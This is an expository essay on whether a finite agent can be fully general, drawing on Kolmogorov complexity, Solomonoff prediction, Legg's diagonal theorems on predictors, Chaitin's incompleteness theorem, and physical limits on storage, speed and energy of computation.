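# Can any agent with finite resources be fully general? Algorithmic information theory and the limits of generality

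## What "fully general" can mean, and the ideas the argument needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means machine intelligence that works across many kinds of task instead of one. Algorithmic information theory is a branch of theoretical computer science that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s. Both subjects bear on the old question of whether an agent (a system that receives observations and chooses actions) can be intelligent at everything with finite memory, time and energy. Many researchers answer no, and some cite algorithmic information theory as the reason. Whether they are right depends on what "everything" covers and how well the agent has to do, and people in the debate have meant at least four different things by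 "fully general".

### Where the claim comes from

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularized the term AGI by using it as the title of an edited book, has repeatedly claimed that no agent with finite resources can be fully general. In a 2002 email he based this on algorithmic information theory, adapting Chaitin's remark about theorems to say that a ten-pound program cannot solve a twenty-pound problem. In April 2008, on a mailing list for AGI researchers, he wrote that truly general AI is possible only with infinite processing power, which physics probably does not allow. He added that nobody yet knew how much generality a given amount of processing power could provide. His correspondent called the first point trivial and argued for a stronger one, that any useful intelligence must have strong assumptions about the world built into it, because an algorithm without them has to search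 a space that grows exponentially with its senses and its memory.

By then a research community had formed around the term. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) surveyed it and described its goal as intelligence comparable to that of humans and perhaps eventually greater, which is a far lower bar than unlimited generality. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) lists points on which he sees fairly broad agreement in the AI community. One reads: "Arbitrarily general intelligence is likely not possible given realistic resource constraints". The next is that real systems can have "varying degrees of limited generality", but each will learn some things far more efficiently than others and will be unacceptably slow at some learning tasks. He infers that every real general intelligence is biased toward certain goals and environments.

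The wording is cautious, and Goertzel offers it as common ground, without a proof. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* (2017), Goertzel and Monroe had said more bluntly that a totally general system is a fiction, though perhaps a useful mathematical one. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) restates the point, rejecting the notion of "universal intelligence" because any physical agent has finite memory, finite computing speed and a finite channel to its surroundings.

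Goertzel did not intend any of this as an argument against building AGI. The opening chapter of his edited book, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasts AGI, which appears "quite possible", with the perpetual motion machine, which well-established physical laws strongly imply is impossible.

### Four meanings, and one example

Suppose a program reads a sequence of bits (zeros and ones) and has to guess each bit before it appears. Each possible sequence is a task, and the score is the share of correct guesses. This simple setup covers many problems, because text, sensor readings and an opponent's chess moves can all be encoded as bits.

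Suppose first that "fully general" means best possible at every task. For any computable sequence, there is a specialist predictor that has the whole pattern built in and never errs, so a predictor that is best at every task must never err on any computable sequence. This is impossible because some sequences start with 0 and others with 1, and the predictor must guess the first bit before it has seen anything that could tell them apart. More memory or speed would not help, because the predictor lacks information about which sequence it faces. An agent with infinite resources would fail in the same way, so this limit is not specific to finite agents.

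A weaker demand is that the predictor do well, without having to match the specialists, on every sequence that some program can generate, using a fixed amount of memory and a fixed amount of time per guess. Doing well might mean getting nine guesses in ten right over the long run. Goertzel's claim bears most directly on this demand, and a simple case suggests why no program meets it. Suppose someone tosses a coin a billion times, records the results, and repeats that billion-bit block forever. The sequence is perfectly regular, but to predict it a program must store the block or something equivalent. A program with a million bits of memory cannot, and for almost every choice of block it will do little better than chance.

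In an email exchange about what finite minds can understand, one participant made much the same point: some objects resist compression and will not fit into any finite head. Lee Corbin replied that the discussion had assumed unlimited pencils and paper. Under that assumption, the agent is still a finite program, but it can use as much time, memory and data as it needs, and the question is whether it eventually learns each task. Voss (2002) comes close to this in *Essentials of general intelligence*, where he describes general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". With enough paper, the learner can copy out the billion-bit block and, once it has noticed the repetition, makes no more mistakes.

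Theorems on universal prediction show that a single scheme can reach the lowest attainable error rate on a long sequence from any finite-state machine (a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states). A correspondent of Goertzel's cited these theorems in December 2000. Goertzel (2000), in *Is generalisation a limit to intelligence?*, accepted them but doubted that they were much use outside narrow domains such as text compression. An ideal predictor can learn every sequence in the much larger class of all computable sequences, but it is not a program, and no program can match it.

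Most people who work on AGI have something more modest in mind, a system as broad as a human being. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) drew on Nils Nilsson's picture of systems that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* gives the simplest reading of the term as a machine that equals or surpasses humans. For the bit predictor, this means doing at least as well as people on the sequences that people can predict. Finite resources don't rule this out, because human brains are finite and already do it. But humans aren't general in any of the stronger senses. For example, Goertzel and Monroe observe that we are much smarter in three-dimensional space than we would be in seventeen dimensions.

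### Programs, universal machines and the halting problem

A program is a finite list of instructions, which one can write as a finite string of bits. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single fixed machine can run every program. Given a program's text and an input, the machine follows the program's instructions, if it has enough memory and time. Such a machine is called universal, and every ordinary computer approximates one.

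Universality of this kind is easy to achieve and should not be mistaken for general intelligence. A laptop can run a perfect predictor for the digits of pi once somebody supplies the program, but finding the program is the part that takes intelligence. The proviso about memory and time also matters more than it seems. Pei Wang objects in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that theoretical models such as the Turing machine either ignore the finiteness of real computers or take "finite" to mean "as large as needed".

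A sequence is computable if some program prints it bit by bit, producing each bit after a finite time. Most sequences are not computable, because all programs can be listed, shortest first, and Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every infinite sequence of bits. In discussions of total generality, the requirement is therefore success at every *computable* task, since no program can produce an uncomputable sequence. Marcus Hutter defended this restriction in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) by arguing that the part of the world relevant to humans seems to be mainly computable.

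The best-known uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Running the program settles the question only if it stops. Suppose some program H could always decide. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to decide whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs yes and stopping if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D and no program can always decide. In terms of the running example, this means that no program prints the whole sequence whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program on the list stops and 0 if it does not, even though every bit has a definite value.

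The proof requires unlimited memory. A deterministic program confined to m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it is still running after 2^m steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard argues that the theoretical difficulties of infinite sets are unnecessary in a finite universe, and has agents model their surroundings with programs whose memory limit is known in advance. Knowing the limit makes it possible in principle to decide whether a program will stop, but this is often impractical, since even 300 bits of memory can mean waiting about 10^90 steps.

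### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine, print x and stop.

A program that prints a string of one million 7s needs only an instruction to print 7 repeatedly and the number one million, which takes 20 bits, so the string's K is perhaps a few hundred bits. A record of a million coin tosses can always be printed by a program that contains the whole record, which is a little over a million bits long, and there is almost certainly no program much shorter. This is because there are 2^1,000,000 possible records but fewer than 2^999,990 programs shorter than 999,990 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one record in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the record itself.

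A string can look random and still have low complexity. The first million binary digits of pi look like coin tosses, but a short program generates them.

No program computes K for every string. If one did, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. (If the program were longer than a million bits, a higher threshold would give the same contradiction, since writing a bigger number takes only a few more digits.) We can still find an upper bound, because K is no larger than the combined length of a compressed file and its decompressor, but a shorter program may always turn up. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) says that the generality of these methods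 "comes at the price of uncomputability".

K also depends on the reference machine, but the invariance theorem limits by how much. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that the values of K(x) measured on U and V differ by at most c for every string x. The proof uses an interpreter, a program for U that reads programs for V and runs them. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for x gives a U-program for x that is longer by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

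The constant c hardly matters for very long strings, but the theorem does not require it to be small, so for short strings it can be larger than the complexities being compared. Someone could design a universal machine with one particular record of a million tosses wired in, so that a one-bit program prints it. On that machine, the record would be about as simple as a string can be. Goertzel and Monroe regard this as a weakness of the whole approach, because the choice of complexity measure stops mattering only "in the large", while intelligence in the real world always works at a medium scale.

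### Algorithmic probability

Solomonoff was interested in prediction. If the universal machine is fed a program chosen by coin tosses, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so a short program is much more likely than a long one. The algorithmic probability of a string x is the total probability of all the programs that print it. The programs have to be self-delimiting, meaning that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total at or below 1. The shortest program contributes 2^(−K(x)), and Leonid Levin proved that adding all the others changes the total by at most a constant factor. Algorithmic probability is therefore roughly 2^(−K(x)), so simple strings are more probable than complex ones.

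To predict the next bit, one keeps every program whose output so far matches the observed bits, adds up the weights of those that print 0 next and those that print 1, and picks the bit with the larger total. Suppose the observed bits are 01 repeated fifty times. One matching program repeats 01 forever. Another repeats it fifty times and then prints only ones, and it is longer because it has to specify the number fifty and a second rule. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so if the lengths are 40 and 55 bits, the first program outweighs the second by 2^15, or 32,768, to 1, and the prediction is 0.

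If a program of K bits generates the true sequence, this predictor makes at most K mistakes. That program starts with weight 2^(−K) and keeps it, because it is never wrong. Each time the predictor errs, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong bit and is removed. The total weight starts at 1 or less, so after m mistakes at most 2^(−m) is left. This remainder still includes the true program's 2^(−K), so m cannot exceed K. For a sequence with a 300-bit program, the predictor therefore makes at most 300 mistakes, however long the sequence runs. For the billion-bit block, the guarantee is only that it makes no more than about a billion mistakes, roughly one for each bit in the block.

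This is the ideal predictor that learns every computable sequence, and its weights are uncomputable. Calculating them exactly would require knowing everything each program will print, including whether a program that has gone silent will print again, which is the halting problem. Hutter extended the scheme from prediction to action with AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over all computable environments, weighted in the same way. Shane Legg and Hutter later built a measure of intelligence on similar weights. In *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) argue that this line of work is not a practical theory of AI because it leaves out the limits on computation. Hutter's variant AIXItl is computable because it caps the length and running time of the programs it considers, but Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General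 Intelligence*, still counts it among the "physically infeasible" agents.

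## The argument from program length: why a finite program must fail at some tasks

A program of a given length holds a limited amount of information, and there are finitely many programs of that length. Both facts limit what a predictor can do, and the more surprising limit applies even to a program with unlimited memory, time and data. The proofs below use the bit predictor, but they also apply to agents that act, because we can always build an environment that rewards an agent for matching a hidden bit.

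### Counting programs

The counting argument that showed most coin-toss records are incompressible works at any length n, because there are 2^n strings of n bits but at most 2^n − 1 shorter programs. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, illustrates this with an imaginary company that claims its software can shrink every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size. There are 2^1000 files of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^901 strings of 900 bits or less. Many files would therefore share a compressed version with others, and the software could restore only one file from each version.

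This matters for prediction because every good predictor is also a compressor. One can store a string as a predictor and a list of the places where it guesses wrong, then rebuild the string by running the predictor and flipping those guesses. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) gives the exact length of the list, which is about 0.47 bits for each bit of the string if the predictor is wrong one time in ten. Almost all records of a million coin tosses have a complexity of at least 999,990 bits. A predictor that gets nine guesses in ten right on such a record leaves a list of about 469,000 bits, so the predictor itself must be at least 530,000 bits long, however fast it runs.

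This is a rather weak argument against general intelligence, because the strings in question have no pattern and nobody expects an intelligent agent to predict coin tosses. If the record repeats, a short learner can predict it after the first pass, as with the billion-bit block. Failure on a sequence with a fairly simple pattern would be a stronger argument.

### Building a sequence that defeats a given predictor

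*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives such a result. It defines a predictor as a program that takes any finite string of observed bits and, after a finite time, outputs a guess at the next bit. There is no fixed limit on the program's time, its memory, or the number of bits it observes. A predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on, even if it cannot detect when it has reached that point.

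For any predictor p, we can construct a sequence that p gets wrong at every step. The first bit is the opposite of what p guesses when run on the empty string. Each later bit is the opposite of what p guesses when run on all the bits before it. The sequence is still computable, because this procedure is a program for it.

As an example, suppose the predictor guesses whichever bit has been commoner so far, and guesses 0 on a tie.

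| Observed so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 101010…, a very simple pattern, yet the rule predicts every bit wrong. The rule is still sensible. Leshem proves that on the tosses of a biased coin it does as well in the long run as any computable predictor, without knowing the bias in advance. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the rule's long-run error rate is 30%, and no program can achieve a lower one.

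Changing the rule to handle alternation only changes which sequence defeats it. Suppose the new predictor guesses that each bit will equal the bit two places back, and guesses 0 for the first two. It makes one mistake on 101010…, at the first bit, but the construction now gives 11001100…, on which it is wrong every time. If we patched the rule again, or had the predictor switch between several rules based on their past accuracy, the result would still be a program, and the construction would give a sequence that defeats it.

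The defeating sequence is also at most slightly more complex than the predictor. The shortest program that makes the same guesses as p has length K(p). We can turn it into a program for the sequence by adding a fixed piece of code that runs it, flips each guess and feeds the result back as the next bit. If the added code takes c bits, the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. It can be much lower, as it is for 101010….

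Random guessing helps a predictor only a little. If the predictor gives probabilities, the construction estimates them and picks the bit with the lower estimate. Leshem's version of the proof estimates each probability to within one sixth, so the predictor is expected to get at least a third of its guesses wrong. Finer estimates bring this fraction as close as one likes to half, the expected error rate of coin tossing on any sequence. The construction can also start after any finite string, so however well a predictor has done so far, some computable continuation makes it wrong from then on.

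The idea is older than Legg's paper. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) traces it to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam required such a logic to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no logic can meet both requirements.

Solomonoff's ideal predictor satisfies only the first. A program can approximate the predictor's probabilities better and better, but it can never determine how far off the approximation still is. Such approximation does not avoid the proof. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who wants an actual guess has to stop refining at some point. If a program determines when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, so some sequence defeats it. If the stopping decision is not computable, the method is not computable either.

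This bears on Goertzel's remark in 2008 that truly general AI is possible only with infinite processing power. Even with unlimited memory, a truly general machine would have to complete infinitely many steps before each guess, which no computer can do.

Every predictor on real hardware has finite memory, so it fails on an even simpler kind of sequence, one that eventually repeats the same block. If a machine with m bits of memory always receives the opposite of its guess, each state determines the next, so the machine must repeat a state within 2^m steps, and the sequence then repeats too. For example, the rule that copies the bit two places back needs two bits of memory, and the sequence that defeats it has a period of four, which is 2^2.

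### How long a broad predictor has to be

No program learns every computable sequence, so Legg next considers only the simple ones. Let C_n be the set of all sequences with complexity at most n bits. Legg asks whether a short program could learn every sequence in C_n when n is large.

A predictor that learns every sequence in C_n must itself be complex. Suppose p learns all of them. Flipping each of p's predictions produces a sequence that p does not learn, so that sequence lies outside C_n and has complexity greater than n. But its complexity is at most K(p) + c, where c is the length of the flipping code, so K(p) is greater than n − c. If the flipping code takes 100 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits must contain more than 9,900 bits.

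The same bound applies even if a predictor has to get only nine in ten guesses right on every sequence in C_n, because it gets none right on its defeating sequence. But the constant c depends on the reference machine, and the theorem rules nothing out when n is smaller than c.

The bound is also close to the best possible, since Legg describes a predictor for C_n that is only slightly longer than n bits. The predictor stores h, the number of programs up to n bits long that never stop printing. To predict bit k + 1, it runs all the programs up to n bits long in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, finds one whose output matches the k bits observed, and copies its next bit. For small k, some of these h programs may later stop printing. Once k is large enough, only the programs that print forever reach k + 1 bits, and only those printing the true sequence match the observed bits,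 so the predictor is always right from then on. Since h is less than 2^(n+1), storing it takes about n + 1 bits, plus on the order of log n more to mark where it ends.

Nearly the whole length of this predictor is therefore the number h, and no program can compute h for every n. If one could, the predictor could contain that program and n instead of h, and its length would shrink to roughly log n bits, contradicting the lower bound. The number h provides information about which programs will never print again, which the halting problem makes impossible to compute in general. If h is too high, the predictor eventually waits forever, and if h is too low, it may stop waiting before the right program has caught up.

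In Goertzel's terms, the lower bound rules out a ten-pound program that learns *all* the twenty-pound sequences. Goertzel's own version, that a ten-pound program cannot solve a twenty-pound problem, is false for single problems. A program of a few hundred bits can learn the billion-bit block repeated forever, and a predictor that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that begins with a random string of any length and then continues with zeros.

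Some individual sequences do require long predictors, but they have to be specially constructed. Legg pools all the valid predictors shorter than n bits and forms a new predictor that always copies the one with the fewest mistakes so far. He then takes the sequence that makes this new predictor wrong at every step, which means the current leader is always wrong. A predictor that stopped making mistakes would eventually become the leader and be wrong again, so every predictor in the pool keeps making mistakes forever. No program shorter than n bits learns the sequence, although the sequence's complexity is only slightly above n. The length of its shortest program reflects something a learner cannot pick up by observation, whereas almost everything in the program for the billion-bit block can be learned that way.

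### Chaitin's theorem, and predictors that nobody can verify

Legg's last theorem shows that, beyond a certain n, mathematicians cannot find the right h by proving that a particular predictor works. He modelled its proof on an earlier one by Chaitin.

Chaitin's incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to list all their theorems. Standard arithmetic and set theory are examples. For each consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a number N such that the system proves no statement of the form "K(x) is greater than N" about any particular string x. Yet all but finitely many strings have a complexity greater than N.

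The proof resembles the proof that K is uncomputable, but the program searches through theorems instead of computing K. Suppose a program lists the theorems of the system until it finds one of the form "K(x) is greater than N", then prints that x. The program has to contain the axioms and rules, the search code, and the number N, which takes only about log N bits. If the axioms, rules and search code take 10,000 bits and N is 20,000, which takes 15 bits, the program is little more than 10,000 bits long. If it ever found such a theorem, it would print a string x whose complexity is supposedly above 20,000, even though the program is only about half that length. The theorem would therefore be false. The system could also prove that K(x) is less than 20,000, by following the program's finite run step by step, and so would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore has no such theorem.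 *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) adds that one can calculate a suitable N from the axioms, but that no general method takes N and produces a string whose complexity exceeds it.

Estimates of N vary with the reference machine, but Shen puts it below about 100,000 for most natural choices. If someone tosses a coin a million times, the record's complexity is almost certainly above 100,000, yet neither arithmetic nor set theory can prove it. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin later wrote the search as a working program and found that a system of complexity n cannot prove that any specific object has complexity above n + 4,696.

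The theorem's meaning is more disputed. In *Gödel's Theorem and Information* (1982), Chaitin argues that one cannot derive a theorem from axioms that contain less information than it does. Goertzel extended this claim from theorems to problems. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because a few short axioms prove that x = x for every string x, including strings far more complex than the axioms. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports that Michiel van Lambalgen, Don Fallis and Panu Raatikainen all criticised the related idea that the complexity of a formal system measures its power. Chaitin's proof limits what a system can establish about complexity, but it does not rank systems in general by what they can prove, so it does not support a general ranking of agents by program length.

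Legg's theorem replaces "K(x) is greater than N" with "p learns every sequence in C_n". Suppose a formal system could prove such a statement for some large n. A short program could then search the system's proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and print the predictor p. That program needs the axioms, the search code and n, so K(p) would be at most a constant plus a term of order log n. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the argument needs the upper bound.) The earlier theorem shows that K(p) is greater than n − c, and the two bounds contradict each other for large n. So for every n above some m, predictors for C_n exist, but the system cannot prove that any particular one works.

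Legg states the theorem for consistent systems, but the proof also assumes that whatever the system proves about predictors is true. Chaitin's argument needs only consistency because a finite computation can refute any false claim that a string is complex. There may be no finite computation that refutes a false claim that a predictor will learn infinitely many bits of every sequence in a large set. The difference hardly matters for ordinary mathematics, since mathematicians generally take its theorems to be true. Legg puts m at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, though he does not show how he arrived at this figure.

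He concludes that mathematics cannot find these predictors, and that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. The first conclusion is stronger than the proof allows. For any n, mathematicians can write down a finite list of candidates, one for each possible value of h, and prove that at least one of them learns everything in C_n, but they cannot prove which one. Somebody could have the right predictor on a computer and have excellent reasons to trust it from its record, even though no proof exists that it is the right one.

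### What an agent can gain from data

An agent rarely has to rely on its original program alone. The relevant limit follows from two theorems in Shen's survey. Applying a fixed computable procedure to a string raises its complexity by at most a constant, and the complexity of a pair of strings is at most the sum of their complexities plus a logarithmic term. What an agent outputs is the result of running its program on its observations. Therefore

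K(output) ≤ K(program) + K(observations) + 2 log K(program) + a constant.

For a program of a million bits, the logarithmic term is about 40 bits. If the agent has read a billion incompressible bits, then under this inequality its output can have a complexity of about a billion bits, a thousand times that of the program it started with. If the agent tosses coins internally, the results count as observations. The same bound applies to anything the agent writes into its own memory, including a new version of its program.

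Legg's theorems already allow the predictor unlimited data from the sequence it is trying to learn, so access to data does not by itself get round them. Those data don't help with the defeating sequence, because each new bit comes from a process that takes account of everything the predictor will do with the earlier ones. Data from elsewhere can help. If an agent with program p reads a string d before the sequence begins, it then behaves as a predictor whose complexity may be as high as K(p) + K(d), and the lower bound no longer rules out its learning every sequence up to about that complexity. It now has a different defeating sequence, which may also be about that complex. Further reading can raise the limit again, but the agent has only read a finite amount at any moment, so the limit is always finite.

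The inequality gives an upper bound, and whether an agent gets near it depends on the data. A billion coin tosses raise the complexity of the agent's memory by a billion bits but don't help it identify which programs will never print again. The right h, only a few thousand bits long, would increase its generality far more.

Without outside data, an agent can hardly raise its Kolmogorov complexity. After a trillion steps, the original program and the number of steps determine everything in its memory, and writing down the number of steps takes only a few dozen bits. This also applies to an agent that spends the time rewriting its own code. But Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure running time. The new code might give in a second an answer that would have taken the old code a century, even though the two could have almost the same complexity.

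### What it takes to produce the defeating sequence

Legg's construction produces each bit by running the predictor on all the bits before it, so generating the sequence never needs much more computation per bit than the predictor uses per guess. Defeating a crude predictor may need far less, since a device can print 101010… without counting anything, but defeating a powerful predictor takes more computation.

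Legg shows this with one short predictor that learns a very large class of sequences. After n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, discards those whose output disagrees with the bits seen so far, and predicts the next bit using the first program left on the list. Each wrong program can cause only one mistake, because the predictor then discards it. Only finitely many programs come before the right one, so the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. It learns every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps for all sufficiently large n, which includes nearly any sequence of practical interest. A suitably altered predictor could use a limit of 2^(2^n), or any other computable limit.

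This is consistent with the theorem about program length, because the time limit replaces h. The predictor stops waiting for each program after a set time, so it no longer needs information about which programs will never print again. The diagonal construction still gives a fairly simple sequence that defeats it. But the predictor learns every sequence that is quick to compute, so every program for the defeating sequence must, for infinitely many n, take at least 2^n steps to reach the nth bit. For n = 100, 2^n is about 10^30. Legg concludes that the sequences which only long predictors can learn are practically impossible to compute.

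If the tasks are also limited, a single agent can learn them all with a known maximum number of mistakes. Consider the sequences that programs of at most n bits can generate using at most t steps per bit, with each sequence stopped after some fixed length. An agent can run all the programs, drop any that exceeds the time limit or whose output doesn't match the observed bits, and predict each next bit by majority vote among the rest. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs, so by the same halving argument as for the ideal predictor, the agent makes at most n mistakes on any sequence in the class. For n = 20, it runs about two million programs and makes at most 20 mistakes. The agent's own program is short, containing little more than n, t and a loop, but the computation doubles with every bit added to n.

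So for a class of this kind, a large enough agent can always learn all of it, but that agent must lie outside the class. Leshem proves both claims for primitive-recursive predictors, programs that always finish because each loop has a limit fixed before it starts. He builds a computable predictor that, in the long run, does as well as any of them on every sequence. It uses more and more of them over time and gives more weight to those with better records. After N guesses, its expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the eth predictor on his list by at most 2^e plus a multiple of √N, so any excess per guess shrinks towards zero. He also proves that no primitive-recursive predictor can do the same, by building a sequence that defeats it. The method also works for all predictors within a fixed limit on time or memory. It cannot extend to all computable predictors, because it would then produce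 a computable predictor that does as well as any other on every sequence, and that predictor would have to do well on the sequence that defeats it.

Practical learners do not run through lists of programs, but they may come close to the ideal predictor on average. Suppose a predictor falls short of the ideal by η bits, averaged over environments with weights of about 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of the environment. An environment with K = 20 has a weight of about one in a million, so the predictor can do very badly there with little effect on the average. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) proves that the error in a single environment can be of the order of η × 2^K, and that infinitely many computable environments allow an error of this size. The error can be larger still if the agent acts differently in use from how it acted while collecting data. The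 paper also gives a diagonal argument against any one fixed computable predictor, but that argument does not settle what predictors can achieve over a limited number of steps or in a restricted class of environments.

Legg considered limiting the computation used to generate each bit of the sequence, but found that this alone makes the problem trivial, because his one short predictor can then learn every such sequence if it has enough time. He suggested also limiting the predictor's resources and taking into account how quickly it learns, which he expected to be much harder to analyse.

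## The argument from space, time and energy

The theorems about program length still allow a specialized program for every computable task, with the answer built in. Physics can rule out some of these programs, because running them may take more memory or more steps than the universe can supply. Physicists have worked out limits on memory, speed and heat that apply to machines of any design.

### How much a region can store

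The entropy of a system, measured in bits, is the amount of information needed to specify its exact microscopic state. The maximum entropy of a system is therefore also the most information it can store. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a system with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, the basic scale of quantum physics. The energy includes the energy of the system's mass, mc². For one kilogram in a sphere of one litre, the limit is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. A human brain has roughly this mass and volume, so its limit is similar.

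Bekenstein argued for the bound with a thought experiment about dropping an object into a black hole. The object's entropy disappears from the outside world, and the black hole's entropy grows by an amount that depends on the energy it absorbs. If the object held more entropy than the bound allows, total entropy would fall, violating the second law of thermodynamics. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, Bekenstein (2005) says that nobody now disputes the bound for complete, isolated systems with weak gravity, though it may not hold for large pieces of the universe.

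He finds that the proposed counterexamples leave out some of the energy. In one, Don Page divided a sphere into many thin shells with conducting walls and let a single photon occupy any of them. Adding shells increases the number of possible states, while the photon's energy stays about the same. But conducting walls must contain charged particles, whose mass provides more than enough energy to satisfy the bound.

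So every agent of finite size and energy has a finite number of states, and it fails on some eventually repeating sequence. This matters little in practice at such a scale, because the repetition might not begin for 2^(10^42) steps.

### How fast energy can compute

Two quantum states are perfectly distinguishable only if their overlap is zero. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy takes at least h/(4E) to reach a state perfectly distinguishable from its present one, where h is Planck's constant. *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives the proof in a few lines. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels, each with a phase that turns at a rate proportional to its energy. Applying the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) to each level shows that the real part of the overlap after time t is at least 1 − 4Et/h plus 2/π times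 the imaginary part. When the overlap is zero, both parts are zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) derives a limit on computers from this by assuming that each logical operation moves some part of the machine into a state distinguishable from its previous one. A machine with energy E can then perform at most 4E/h operations per second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each one runs proportionally slower. One kilogram of matter has an energy of 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives Lloyd's figure of 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second.

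Hans-Joachim Bremermann had derived a similar limit in the 1960s from Heisenberg's uncertainty relation between energy and time. His limit is c²/h, or about 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation, and the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) describes the validity of his treatment as "largely disputed".

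Lloyd's step from physics to computing also has a gap. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum computer whose state is spread over many stages of a calculation. Successive states overlap heavily, so the machine can carry out any number of operations while passing through only about three distinguishable states. The number of operations per second for a given energy therefore has no upper limit. However, the register that tracks the stages grows with the length of the calculation. Jordan concludes that a true speed limit also needs assumptions about how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel.

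To estimate memory, Lloyd imagined converting the whole kilogram into radiation inside a one-litre box. The radiation would have a temperature of about 600 million degrees and could store 2.13 × 10^31 bits, far below Bekenstein's limit. Lloyd compared its state to a thermonuclear explosion. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus would hold about 10^25 bits and might perform 10^40 operations per second.

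In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd (2002) applied the same formulas to everything within the distance light has travelled since the Big Bang. He found that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits, or on 10^120 bits if gravity can also store information. These figures are rough because Lloyd took the universe to be ten billion years old and dropped constant factors. The current estimate of 13.8 billion years raises the number of operations to at most 10^122. *Universal Limits on Computation* calculates that, if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, the computation still available to any one observer is also finite and is comparable to Lloyd's figure for the past.

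### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit releases heat. The laws of physics never merge two microscopic states into one, so the erased information ends up in the random motion of the surroundings. The minimum heat is k_B T ln 2 per bit, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

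A device that uses 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, can therefore erase at most 20 / (2.9 × 10^-21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits per second. Present chips are far below this limit. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, put the energy of one operation in a modern transistor at about 10^-16 joules, about 35,000 times Landauer's minimum, so 20 watts is enough for about 2 × 10^17 operations per second.

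Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. AND, which outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, loses information because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. The Toffoli gate avoids this loss. It takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. The gate can run backwards because it keeps those two bits.

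Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that reversible steps like this are enough for any computation. The machine computes the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the computation in reverse, which returns its working memory to its initial state without erasing any information. In principle, the machine recovers the energy it used. Because Landauer's limit restricts only how much a machine can erase, it does not limit how much the machine can compute.

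Real machines make errors, though, and correcting an error means discarding the information about what went wrong. Reilly and Lloyd point out that the energy needed for this grows in proportion to the number of steps, however low the error rate. At full speed, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would have to keep its errors below about one in ten billion operations, and even then it would give off 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd concludes that it would have to run more slowly.

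### From physical limits to impossible tasks

None of these limits shows that any particular task is impossible. If every problem had a fast algorithm, 10^50 operations per second would be enough to solve them all.

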